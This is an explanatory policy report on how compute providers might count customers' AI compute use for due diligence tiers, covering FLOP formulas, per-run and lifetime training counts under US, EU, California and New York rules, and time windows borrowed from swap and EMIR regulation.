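# Counting compute for customer due diligence tiers: time windows, workloads and affiliated companies

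## Due diligence tiers and the four choices in counting compute

Customer due diligence is the work a business does to find out who its customers are, who owns them and what they want its product for. Banks have had to do it for decades. Some laws and proposals would put a similar duty on compute providers, which are the cloud companies and data-center operators that rent out computing power ("compute") for artificial intelligence. Under several of these schemes, a customer whose compute use passes a threshold enters a higher due diligence tier, and the provider has to ask more questions and keep more records.

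Somebody then has to work out how much compute the customer uses, and the total depends on what is counted. A company that looks small at one provider in one month can be large when its use is counted over a year or when its subsidiaries' use is included.

### Why compute, and what a tier does

Developers train and run the most advanced AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and many of them rent those chips because a data center costs so much to build. This concentration of compute is the main argument for sorting customers by how much they use. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that checks on the heaviest users reach the small group of firms building frontier systems and keep the burden on everyone else low. Providers already hold most of the information needed for these checks. They bill by the chip and the hour, so they know which chips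 a customer had, and for how long, without looking at its code or data. A provider can also end access to a rented chip at any moment, whereas no government can call back a chip that a buyer has taken abroad.

Compute is only a rough guide to danger. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, concede that some less advanced models, which need little compute, already raise concerns about biochemical weapons. They leave those models to other safeguards. Better training methods also let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated.

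"Know your customer" (KYC) is the banking term for this kind of checking. US law requires banks to identify their customers and the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company), monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Customers who look riskier get "enhanced due diligence". A compute tier would also require enhanced checks, but the trigger would be the amount of compute a customer uses. In the version Egan and Heim outline, a customer above the threshold would provide proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and beneficial owners, and a general description of what it wants the compute for. The provider would verify these against government registries and lists of restricted parties, and would keep monitoring for use that does not fit the stated purpose.

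The provider has to do this during the project, because the total becomes known only as the customer works. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached 100 percent before passing the checks would lose access. They expect this to happen rarely, because anyone who wants thousands of chips usually has to reserve them in advance and negotiate with a sales team, so the provider learns the size of the order before the work begins.

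When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in any one day, some customers began splitting their deposits across accounts and days to avoid the reports. Bankers call this structuring, and it is a crime under US law. Customers can get around a compute threshold in the same way, by splitting a project across months, accounts, providers or companies.

### Work done and capacity held

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. The number of FLOP measures work done, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. Customers are billed in chip-hours, and one chip-hour is one chip rented for one hour. US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the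 chip handles. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that do many short operations on the same scale as chips that do fewer long ones. TPP is a kind of speed, so it doesn't measure how long anyone used the chip.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula that leads from a customer's bill to a quantity of work:

FLOP = peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

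Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the customer's job actually achieves. Suppose a chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 16,000. One customer rents 1,000 of these chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 percent utilisation. The work comes to 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 × 1,000, or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Another customer rents 10,000 of the chips for 10 days at the same utilisation. It does the same amount of work and pays for the same 2.4 million chip-hours, but has ten times the peak speed, 10^19 FLOP/s against 10^18. A threshold on work would treat both customers the same, whereas a threshold on capacity set between the two peaks would cover only the second. The capacity threshold would also cover a customer that reserved 10,000 chips and left them idle.

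Some proposals use both measures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls a cluster "large-scale" if it can match the speed of thousands of top-end AI chips, regardless of how long it runs. It calls compute use "large-scale" if it would keep thousands of such chips busy for several months.

The formula's weakness is the utilisation figure. If a customer's software runs at 20 percent of peak instead of 40, the FLOP fall by half but the bill stays the same. Egan and Heim describe the accumulated total as easy for a provider to identify, because cloud companies charge by the hour. That is true of chip-hours, but to count FLOP, a rule must also specify whose utilisation figure to use or set one figure for everyone.

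### The 2023 scheme and the 2024 Commerce proposal

Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote in response to a gap in US export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud. Microsoft had already called for KYC in AI, and Egan and Heim developed the idea into a scheme with a threshold in total FLOP. They proposed starting at the amount developers had needed to train models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, then among the most capable. They cited an estimate that training GPT-4 had cost $50 million, and reasoned that any customer above the threshold could afford the paperwork. The government would review the threshold regularly with industry.

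The tiers came from Egan and Heim's suggestion to combine this scheme with an older one. A 2021 executive order had told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, whatever their size. The combined scheme would apply light checks to all customers and full due diligence to those above the frontier threshold.

Commerce published its own proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024. It covered US providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage and networks on which customers run software of their choice. The proposal had two main parts.

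Under the first part, each provider would run a written customer identification program and require its foreign resellers to do the same. The provider would collect every prospective customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would then verify the identity of foreign customers and their foreign beneficial owners. A beneficial owner was anyone who had substantial control over the customer or held at least 25 percent of it.

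The second part rested on a later order, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. A provider would report to Commerce any transaction it knew of that could let a foreign person train a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Commerce left the technical definition of such a model for later, but wrote that its conditions might include an amount of compute used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training.

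Under the proposal, nationality determined whose identity a provider had to verify, and a model's properties determined what the provider had to report. Neither requirement depended on a customer's total use, so the proposal did not create the kind of tiers Egan and Heim had in mind.

Commerce appears to have neither finished nor formally withdrawn the proposal by early December 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy. President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, the source of the reporting duty, in January 2025. The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026) covers the year to the end of October 2026, and the department's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal 2026 outlines three actions by the Bureau of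 Industry and Security: a replacement for an earlier export rule on AI chips, a process for copper tariffs, and looser controls on drones. The cloud proposal's absence from the statement is only weak evidence that it has been abandoned, since the statement describes only the most important planned actions, but nothing suggests that a final rule is close. Meanwhile, a November 2026 export-control rule on remote access to advanced chips, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), covers some of the same subject matter.

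Later writing sometimes overstates the US precedent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says Executive Order 14110 required cloud providers to run identity checks, but the order only directed Commerce to propose that requirement. The idea still has supporters. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers refuse compute above a threshold to unverified customers, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that they report twice a year each customer's total FLOP to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to accredited auditors.

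The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, supported the goal of the Commerce proposal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but wrote that the proposal's deficiencies would make it ineffective. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites ITIF for the view that KYC in the cloud is incompatible with other rules, such as those on privacy. Commerce had answered the privacy objection in advance, saying that either the law did not protect the information or an exemption applied. When providers count compute, the privacy objection is weaker if each uses only its own billing records. A counting rule could also require them to pool those records or trace corporate ownership, which would strengthen the objection.

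### The count as a sum

A counting rule is the full set of instructions that turns raw use into the number a provider or regulator compares with the threshold. For a rule that measures work, the number is a sum:

Count = Σ *a*(entity) × *u*(entity, provider, workload, time)

Here *u* is the compute that one legal entity used at one provider, for one kind of work, at one time. The factor *a* is the share of that use that the rule assigns to the customer, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it. A rule that measures capacity takes a reading at one moment instead of adding up use over time. Whoever writes the rule has to choose which workloads, time window, providers and entities to include.

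The first choice is which workloads to count, and it affects what a provider has to find out. Egan and Heim targeted training, the process by which a model learns from data, and set aside inference, the running of a finished model. But chip-hours accumulate in the same way for both, and Egan and Heim note that a provider cannot always tell which one a customer is doing. A provider that counts only training needs some way to tell them apart, which it would not need if it counted everything. A count of single training runs is narrower still. *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026) reports estimates by the research group Epoch AI that final training runs made up 9.6 percent of research and development compute at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. At those ratios, a developer's total research and development compute is about four to ten times that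 of the run that produces the released model.

Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme has no aggregation window. They based their threshold on the training of one model, but asked providers to monitor the chip-hours a customer accumulates and did not say when that count resets. Without a reset, any customer with steady use eventually reaches the threshold. One that uses a tenth of the threshold each year would reach it in the tenth year, without any change in its business.

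Each provider's billing records cover only its own services, so no single provider can total the compute of a customer that rents from several. Egan and Heim proposed that providers share information to detect this, but warned that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors.

The choice of entities requires an attribution rule, which specifies whose compute use is added together. Attributing use is easily confused with identifying owners. Under the 25 percent test in the Commerce proposal, a provider would have identified the owners behind an account, but would not have had to add that account's use to that of the owners' other companies. The 50 percent rules in US sanctions and export controls do link companies by ownership, but their purpose is to extend restrictions, not to add up quantities.

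Counting compute too narrowly lets a heavy user pass as several light ones and avoid the checks, but counting it too broadly puts ordinary customers through costly checks and produces reports that nobody has time to read.

The details of counting matter more often when many customers are near the threshold. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be far below it and a few far above, so a modest counting error would rarely change a customer's tier. That is plausible for a threshold at the frontier and for customers who do not try to avoid it. A lower threshold would have many more customers near it, and customers who split their compute use to stay under a threshold produce the intermediate totals that Egan and Heim expected to be rare.

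### An invented example

Suppose a tier starts at 10 units of use over twelve months, where one unit is 10^24 FLOP. A parent company, P, is linked to three other companies, and all four rent compute.

| Company | Link to P | Use over twelve months | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | The parent itself | 4 (2 training, 2 inference) | X |
| A | Subsidiary that P wholly owns | 3 | Y |
| J | Joint venture, half owned by P and half by an unrelated firm | 4 | X |
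| V | P controls it by contract and holds no shares | 5, in a single run | Z |

V is a variable interest entity (VIE), a company that another firm controls through contracts rather than majority ownership. None of the four companies reaches 10 alone. Provider X has both P and J as customers, while Y and Z each serve one company and may have no reason to connect it with P. An unrelated firm owns the other half of J and has the same claim to J's 4 units as P does.

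## Counting by training run and over a model's lifetime

Most compute thresholds in AI law apply to models. A developer takes on duties when it trains a model with more than a set number of operations. A compute provider could use the same number for a due diligence tier. The tier's aggregation window would then be either one training run or one model's lifetime.

Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict large amounts of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and in reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. A per-run count measures each run separately, while a lifetime count adds up every run that shaped the finished model. In the earlier example, company P and its affiliates, four companies in all, used 16 units in a year, but their largest single run was V's, at 5 units,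 so a tier starting at 10 units per run would cover none of them.

### Two ways to compute the total

One method works from the model:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it reads. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, so training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

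The other method, the hardware formula, multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time. For the same model, Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which have a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and utilisation of 38 to 43 percent. At 40 percent, the total is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16 percent more than the first method gives, so the two agree fairly well. But a provider that didn't know the utilisation and assumed the chips ran at full speed would get 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. It would then place the model above a 10^26 threshold, although both methods put the total at less than half the threshold.

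The model formula can also give the wrong figure if it counts every parameter. Many recent models are "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the unused ones do no arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives the correct figure of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if it counts only the parameters in use, but 6.0 × 10^25 if it counts all 671 billion.

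Bit length matters mainly for the hardware method. US thresholds count every operation equally regardless of bit length, whereas TPP multiplies by it. A training run therefore has the same count in 8-bit as in 16-bit numbers, but on many recent chips the 8-bit run takes only about half the time. Anyone estimating the count from chip-hours has to know which format the customer used. The gap in speed is growing. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, says Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

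Reinforcement learning needs its own formula because the model first generates attempts, at about 2 operations per parameter per token, and then learns from some of them, at about 6. If a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from a tenth of them, generation takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and learning takes 6 × 10^23. Counting only the learning step would leave out more than three-quarters of the total.

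### What the legal definitions include

The now-revoked Executive Order 14110 applied to any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and the duty on cloud companies had a further condition about the computing cluster. The order did not list which stages of training counted toward the threshold. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both forms of training, so the natural reading includes them, but a developer could have argued otherwise.

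In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to carry out the order's reporting duty. The rule would count compute per run and require reporting when a "training run" exceeded 10^26 operations. The bureau defined training to include fine-tuning, but it did not tell developers to add together the compute from separate runs.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold and counts more kinds of computation towards it. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, part of the act's explanatory preamble, includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation (using another model to write training material) and fine-tuning. Reinforcement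 learning is not among the examples, but it plainly fits the description.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept either of the two formulas, as long as the developer believes its estimate is within 30 percent. They define a model's lifetime as beginning with the large pre-training run and including whatever the same developer does to the model afterwards, even after release. Small experimental runs before the large run are excluded. It is less clear whether to count a large run that the developer abandons and restarts from scratch. The failed run fits the recital's wording, because it was "intended to enhance" capabilities, but it contributed nothing to the model that the article describes. The article's wording should prevail, since a recital only helps to interpret it.

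California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), repeats the order's 10^26 phrase and settles part of what the order left open. The total must include the original training run and any later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or other significant changes that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", where a foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The count therefore covers a model's lifetime, including the training of earlier models it was built from. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation or failed runs, though the singular "the original training run" suggests that abandoned attempts don't count. The law also covers a developer that "intends to use" enough compute, so its duties can begin before the total reaches the threshold.

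New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered smaller models trained on a covered model's outputs, a process called distillation, if the smaller model's own compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's SB 53. The resulting amendments probably removed the distillation test, since SB 53 has nothing like it.

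| | Order 14110 | EU AI Act and guidelines | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Fine-tuning | Probably | Yes | Yes | Follows SB 53 |
| Reinforcement learning | Probably | Yes | Yes | Follows SB 53 |
| Synthetic data | Not addressed | Yes | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Failed runs | Not addressed | Early experiments no; large failed runs unclear | Probably not | Probably not |
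| Distillation | Not addressed | Teacher's outputs yes; teacher's own training unclear | Student's training only | Had its own test in 2025, probably since removed |

None of these definitions covers how a provider should sort its customers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered compute providers as well.

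### Resumed runs, old checkpoints and distilled models

Large training runs are often interrupted. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch of training Llama 3.1 405B, most of them unplanned. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the state of its training, and restart from the latest one. A rule that defined a run as one job in the provider's scheduling system would wrongly count that stretch as 467 runs. Tying the count to the finished model avoids this problem, because interruptions don't change how much training the model received. The two formulas do give slightly different results here, because after each fault the chips repeat the steps since the last checkpoint, which adds to the chip-hours but not to the tokens the model learned from.

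Per-run and lifetime counts can give different results when a developer builds a new model on an old checkpoint. Suppose a base model takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer turns it into version 1 with 1.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. A year later it returns to the base model, trains it on newer text for 3 × 10^25, and adds another 1.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning to make version 2. No single run reaches the 10^26 threshold. The lifetime totals are 9.5 × 10^25 for version 1 and 12.5 × 10^25 for version 2, so only version 2 is over the threshold.

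Under SB 53 version 2 is a frontier model, because the base is a preceding foundation model. Under the EU rules the base model had passed 10^25 before either version existed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's per-run wording would probably have missed both versions. That gap would have been easy to exploit, since a developer could stop a run just short of the threshold and call the rest a new one. (If one company trains the base and another makes version 2, there is also the question of who answers for the result.)

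Lifetime counts cause a different error when used to measure a customer's compute, because they can count a shared base model more than once. The lifetime totals of the two versions add up to 22 × 10^25, but the developer used only 14 × 10^25. A provider that wants a customer's total should add up the customer's training runs, counting each once, and use lifetime counts only for rules about models.

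Distillation produces the widest spread in compute counts. For example, a student model with 100 billion parameters might train on 10 trillion tokens of text, all generated by a teacher model that has a trillion active parameters and took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

| What the count includes | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10^24 |
| The above, and running the teacher to write the text | 2.6 × 10^25 |
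| The above, and training the teacher | 5.3 × 10^26 |

The first total is below both the EU and US thresholds, the second is between them, and the third is above both. SB 53's wording suggests using the first total, while the EU's inclusion of synthetic data suggests using at least the second. The total would not have mattered under the original RAISE Act, because the student's training would cost about $8 million, which is over the $5 million line. This estimate is based on about 4.2 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 an hour, using the earlier example's 10^15 FLOP/s chips at 40 percent utilisation.

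The argument for counting the teacher's training compute is that the student gets much of its ability from the teacher. But one teacher can have hundreds of students, and the full 5 × 10^26 would then count toward each student's total, even if the student only sorts customer emails. A company that buys the teacher's outputs from another developer may not know how much compute the teacher's training used. New York's original approach handled this better by treating distilled models as a separate category instead of adding the teacher's compute to the student's total.

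### Claude models below 10^26

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* adds that these included models that set new performance records. backslashN quotes the announcement as saying that many used "considerably less".

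According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that the low figures already include reinforcement learning and the other stages after pre-training, so a lifetime count would not bring the models over the threshold by adding those stages. But counting the compute used to train a teacher model might. Nesov, an outsider, guesses that one of the models, Opus 4.8, was distilled partly from the larger Mythos 5, and including the teacher could put such a model well above 10^26. Nesov also notes that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to be over the threshold.

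Anthropic concludes that the threshold is too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based on 10^26 alone can miss capable models and had left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside regulation. Since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

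A threshold on pre-training compute alone, which the Commerce Department considered in its 2024 cloud proposal, would leave out reinforcement learning, a stage that can change a model a great deal. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a larger gap for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. The comparisons are rough because the companies ran the tests in different configurations, and the scores don't measure how much compute the reinforcement learning took. Kaplan warns that a limit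 on pre-training would also push developers to do more reinforcement learning.

This matters less for due diligence tiers than for a law like SB 53. The law uses the threshold to decide which models need safety measures, so a capable model below it is exempt. Tiers only determine which customers a provider checks, and the provider can identify a customer without knowing which of the customer's models is dangerous. Anthropic trains many models, runs experiments and serves millions of users, so it would be in the top tier under almost any count of its total use, even if no single model reached 10^26.

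This reply works for large developers but is weaker for a customer that rents chips only for one efficient run, the kind of customer a provider is least likely to know already. backslashN thinks the Anthropic figures are bad news for any scheme that relies on tracking compute, because smaller and less visible projects could catch up. Nesov, who is less worried, guesses that the Claude model Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods cut the requirement to a third, so a model of that level would still need 10^26 FLOP.

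A provider can also reasonably set a lower threshold than a legislator can. On the same chips and at the same assumed price, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs around $140 million, while 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours (10,000 chips for a month) and costs around $14 million. Egan and Heim's point that such customers can afford the paperwork still holds at $14 million. If a check proves unnecessary, the customer only fills in some forms and waits a few days, a much smaller burden than the safety duties that come with a regulated model. So the evidence from Claude is a good reason to set a provider's per-run threshold at 10^25 FLOP or below, and a weaker reason to stop using compute to choose whom to check.

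### What a provider can tell about a run

A provider can often guess that a job is training because the chips run at a steady load and exchange data at regular intervals. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because much of the work is generating text, which is also what a finished model does when it serves users.

The provider cannot tell from the bill or the load whether a job started from random weights or from a checkpoint that had already taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, because the chips behave much the same either way. It also cannot see a teacher model running elsewhere. When the job stops, the provider does not know whether the customer has finished the model, given up on it or paused to test it.

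Moving a run between providers is also quick. A full checkpoint takes roughly 14 bytes per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model's checkpoint is about 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in around 19 minutes. A customer could split a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP by doing 9 × 10^25 at one provider and 3 × 10^25 at another, and neither would have billed for a run above 10^26.

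The developer has the missing information. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log each workload's chip-hours, type, model and data. A provider with access to this log could trace a model back through its checkpoints. But the developer writes the log, and Dean and Larsen argue that their basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent.

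California may move some way towards outside checks. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered and whether outsiders can verify this. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026) announced recommendations for independent testing and verification at every stage of training. An independent verifier could confirm a model's lifetime compute count, so the provider would not have to inspect the customer's work itself.

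SB 1047 would have required providers to check any customer that used compute "sufficient to train a covered model", whatever the customer did with it. This turns a threshold for models into one for customers, which is simpler because a provider can apply it to its own records without finding where any training run begins or ends. Like Egan and Heim's scheme, however, the bill set no period over which to add up a customer's use.

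## Counting over calendar and rolling periods

Financial regulators had to choose a period for adding up a customer's activity long before anyone proposed counting AI compute. Their rules for derivatives and cash differ in how long the period lasts, when it starts and how often the total is calculated.

### Calendar totals, rolling totals and rolling averages

Let *u*(*d*) be the compute a customer uses on day *d*. A fixed calendar window adds up use since 1 January and goes back to zero at the next new year:

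Calendar total on day *t* = Σ *u*(*d*), for *d* from 1 January to *t*

A rolling window always covers the same number of days, ending today. Each day it takes in the newest day and drops the oldest. Over twelve months:

Rolling total on day *t* = Σ *u*(*d*), for *d* from *t* − 364 to *t*

A rolling average takes readings at regular intervals and divides their sum by their number. With twelve month-end readings, *p*₁ to *p*₁₂:

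Rolling average = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₁₂) / 12

Averaging adds nothing when measuring work done. The average of twelve monthly FLOP totals is the yearly total divided by twelve, so a threshold on the average set at one-twelfth of the yearly threshold covers the same customers. Averages are useful for measuring things a customer holds, such as rented chips. If a customer held 1,000 chips all year, twelve month-end readings would add up to 12,000, but their average would be the correct 1,000.

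### The gap at the year end

Suppose a tier starts at a total of *T* per calendar year. A customer uses 0.9*T* in the last quarter of 2026, 0.9*T* in the first quarter of 2027, and nothing before or after.

| Quarter | Use | Calendar total at the end | Rolling twelve-month total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2026 | 0.9*T* | 0.9*T* | 0.9*T* |
| January–March 2027 | 0.9*T* | 0.9*T* | 1.8*T* |
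| April–June 2027 | 0 | 0.9*T* | 1.8*T* |
| July–September 2027 | 0 | 0.9*T* | 1.8*T* |
| October–December 2027 | 0 | 0.9*T* | 0.9*T* |

The customer uses 1.8*T* in six months without reaching the tier on the calendar count, and with better timing it could use almost 2*T*. The rolling total reaches *T* on about 10 January, when the new quarter's use has added the missing 0.1*T*.

Under a calendar count, a customer can avoid the tier without planning to. A training run that happens to start in October stays out because its compute is split between two years, while an identical run that starts in January enters the tier. Company P and its affiliates, which used 16 units in twelve months against a threshold of 10, would also stay out if 8 of those units fell on each side of the new year.

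Even with a rolling window, a customer that uses 0.99*T* in every twelve-month period never enters the tier, although it uses 9.9*T* over ten years. This is acceptable for a tier aimed at heavy users. A developer could in theory stay under the threshold by stretching one large run over several years, but the model would be outdated by the time the run finished.

### A short burst against steady use

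The length of the window also affects which customers look large. Suppose two customers rent the chips from the earlier example, which have a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and run at 40 percent utilisation. Customer A rents 10,000 chips for 20 days and then stops. Customer B rents 2,000 chips all year.

| | Busiest 30 days | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
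| Customer B | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

A's compute is more than three times B's over 30 days, but B's is almost four times A's over twelve months. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP over twelve months covers only B, and a threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP over 30 days covers only A. A's pattern looks more like a training run, while B could be a company that serves a finished model to its users. But a 30-day window is a poor way to find training runs, because many last longer. A steady 90-day run would use only a third of its compute in any 30 days.

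Anyone who changes the window also has to reconsider the threshold. Shortening the window while keeping the threshold at *T* covers fewer customers, since everyone who uses *T* in 30 days also uses at least *T* in twelve months. Cutting the threshold in proportion to the window covers more. A customer that uses *T* in a year must use at least *T*/12 in its busiest month, so a monthly threshold of *T*/12 covers everyone the yearly one does, plus customers that reach *T*/12 in one month but use less than *T* over the year. If the yearly threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a twelfth of that costs only about $1.2 million at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, so the monthly threshold would cover many ordinary businesses.

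Two thresholds together work better. A tier that starts at 10^25 FLOP in twelve months or 5 × 10^24 in 30 days covers both A and B but leaves out most smaller customers. The US similarly limits purchases of certain cold medicines both per day and per 30 days. A threshold on capacity could cover A on its first day.

### Swap dealers and the preceding twelve months

The closest precedent for a rolling total comes from derivatives regulation. In a swap, two parties exchange payments, for example a fixed rate of interest on $100 million against a variable one. The $100 million is the swap's notional value, which the parties use to calculate the payments but usually don't exchange. US firms that deal in swaps must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and follow its rules on conduct and reporting, unless they deal very little.

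The CFTC's *De Minimis Exception to the Swap Dealer Definition* (2018) set the exemption's limit at $8 billion of dealing over the preceding twelve months. Every new swap adds its full notional value, even if it cancels out an earlier one. A firm must also count the dealing of any company that controls it, that it controls, or that shares its controlling owner. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) uses the same window and the same kind of group for swaps based on securities. Because the window has no fixed starting date, a dealer gains nothing by moving business from December to January.

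The same time window can be used for several thresholds. An earlier CFTC notice, reproduced by vLex, describes a separate limit of $25 million over the same twelve months for swaps with "special entities", which include local governments and pension plans. The revoked Executive Order 14110 similarly set a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data. In 2015 CFTC staff also discussed regulating dealers in several tiers, but the 2018 rule kept the single $8 billion limit for general dealing.

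The CFTC's treatment of firms that cross the limit is only partly a good model for compute. A firm has two months from the end of the month in which it crosses the limit to apply for registration. That suits a dealer, whose business continues for years, but a compute customer could finish a whole training run in that time. The exit rule suits compute better. A dealer that is back under the limit can withdraw only after at least twelve months of registration, so a firm close to the limit doesn't keep registering and withdrawing.

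### EMIR and the average position

The EU's European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) sets clearing thresholds for the over-the-counter derivatives a firm holds, which are derivatives that firms trade directly with each other. A firm above a threshold has to clear certain contracts, meaning a central institution steps between the two parties and takes on the risk that one of them fails to pay. Before a revision in 2026, the threshold was €1 billion of notional value for credit derivatives and €3 billion for interest-rate derivatives.

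EMIR originally tested non-financial firms on their average position over 30 working days. The European Commission then proposed a single yearly test based on March, April and May. According to *Clearing thresholds under EMIR Regulation and Regulatory Technical Standards on OTC derivatives*, the version that took effect on 17 June 2019 uses the average of month-end positions over the previous twelve months. A brief peak therefore counts for much less than it did under the 30-day test, and a similar change would have helped Customer A.

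Financial firms must include their whole group's contracts, as Chambers' *EMIR 3 revision and recalibration of the clearing threshold regime* explains, while non-financial firms can leave out contracts that hedge their business risks. The latest revision, EMIR 3, adds a separate calculation for uncleared contracts. The current text of *Article 4a Financial counterparties that are subject to the clearing obligation*, on the website of the EU's markets supervisor, ESMA, also keeps the twelve-month average.

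EMIR requires the calculation only once every twelve months, so a firm can sometimes still pass the test by splitting its activity across two periods, which a rolling window should prevent. Insight Investment, an asset manager, gives the period for one recent calculation as 1 June 2025 to 31 May 2026. Suppose a firm held positions of 3*T* from March to August and nothing otherwise. Each June-to-May period would contain three month-ends at 3*T*, for an average of 0.75*T*, and the firm would pass both times. An average taken at the end of August would be 1.5*T*. Mondaq's *What will the revised EMIR clearing thresholds mean for you* notes that firms may recalculate early, but a firm that benefits from its June date has no reason to do so.

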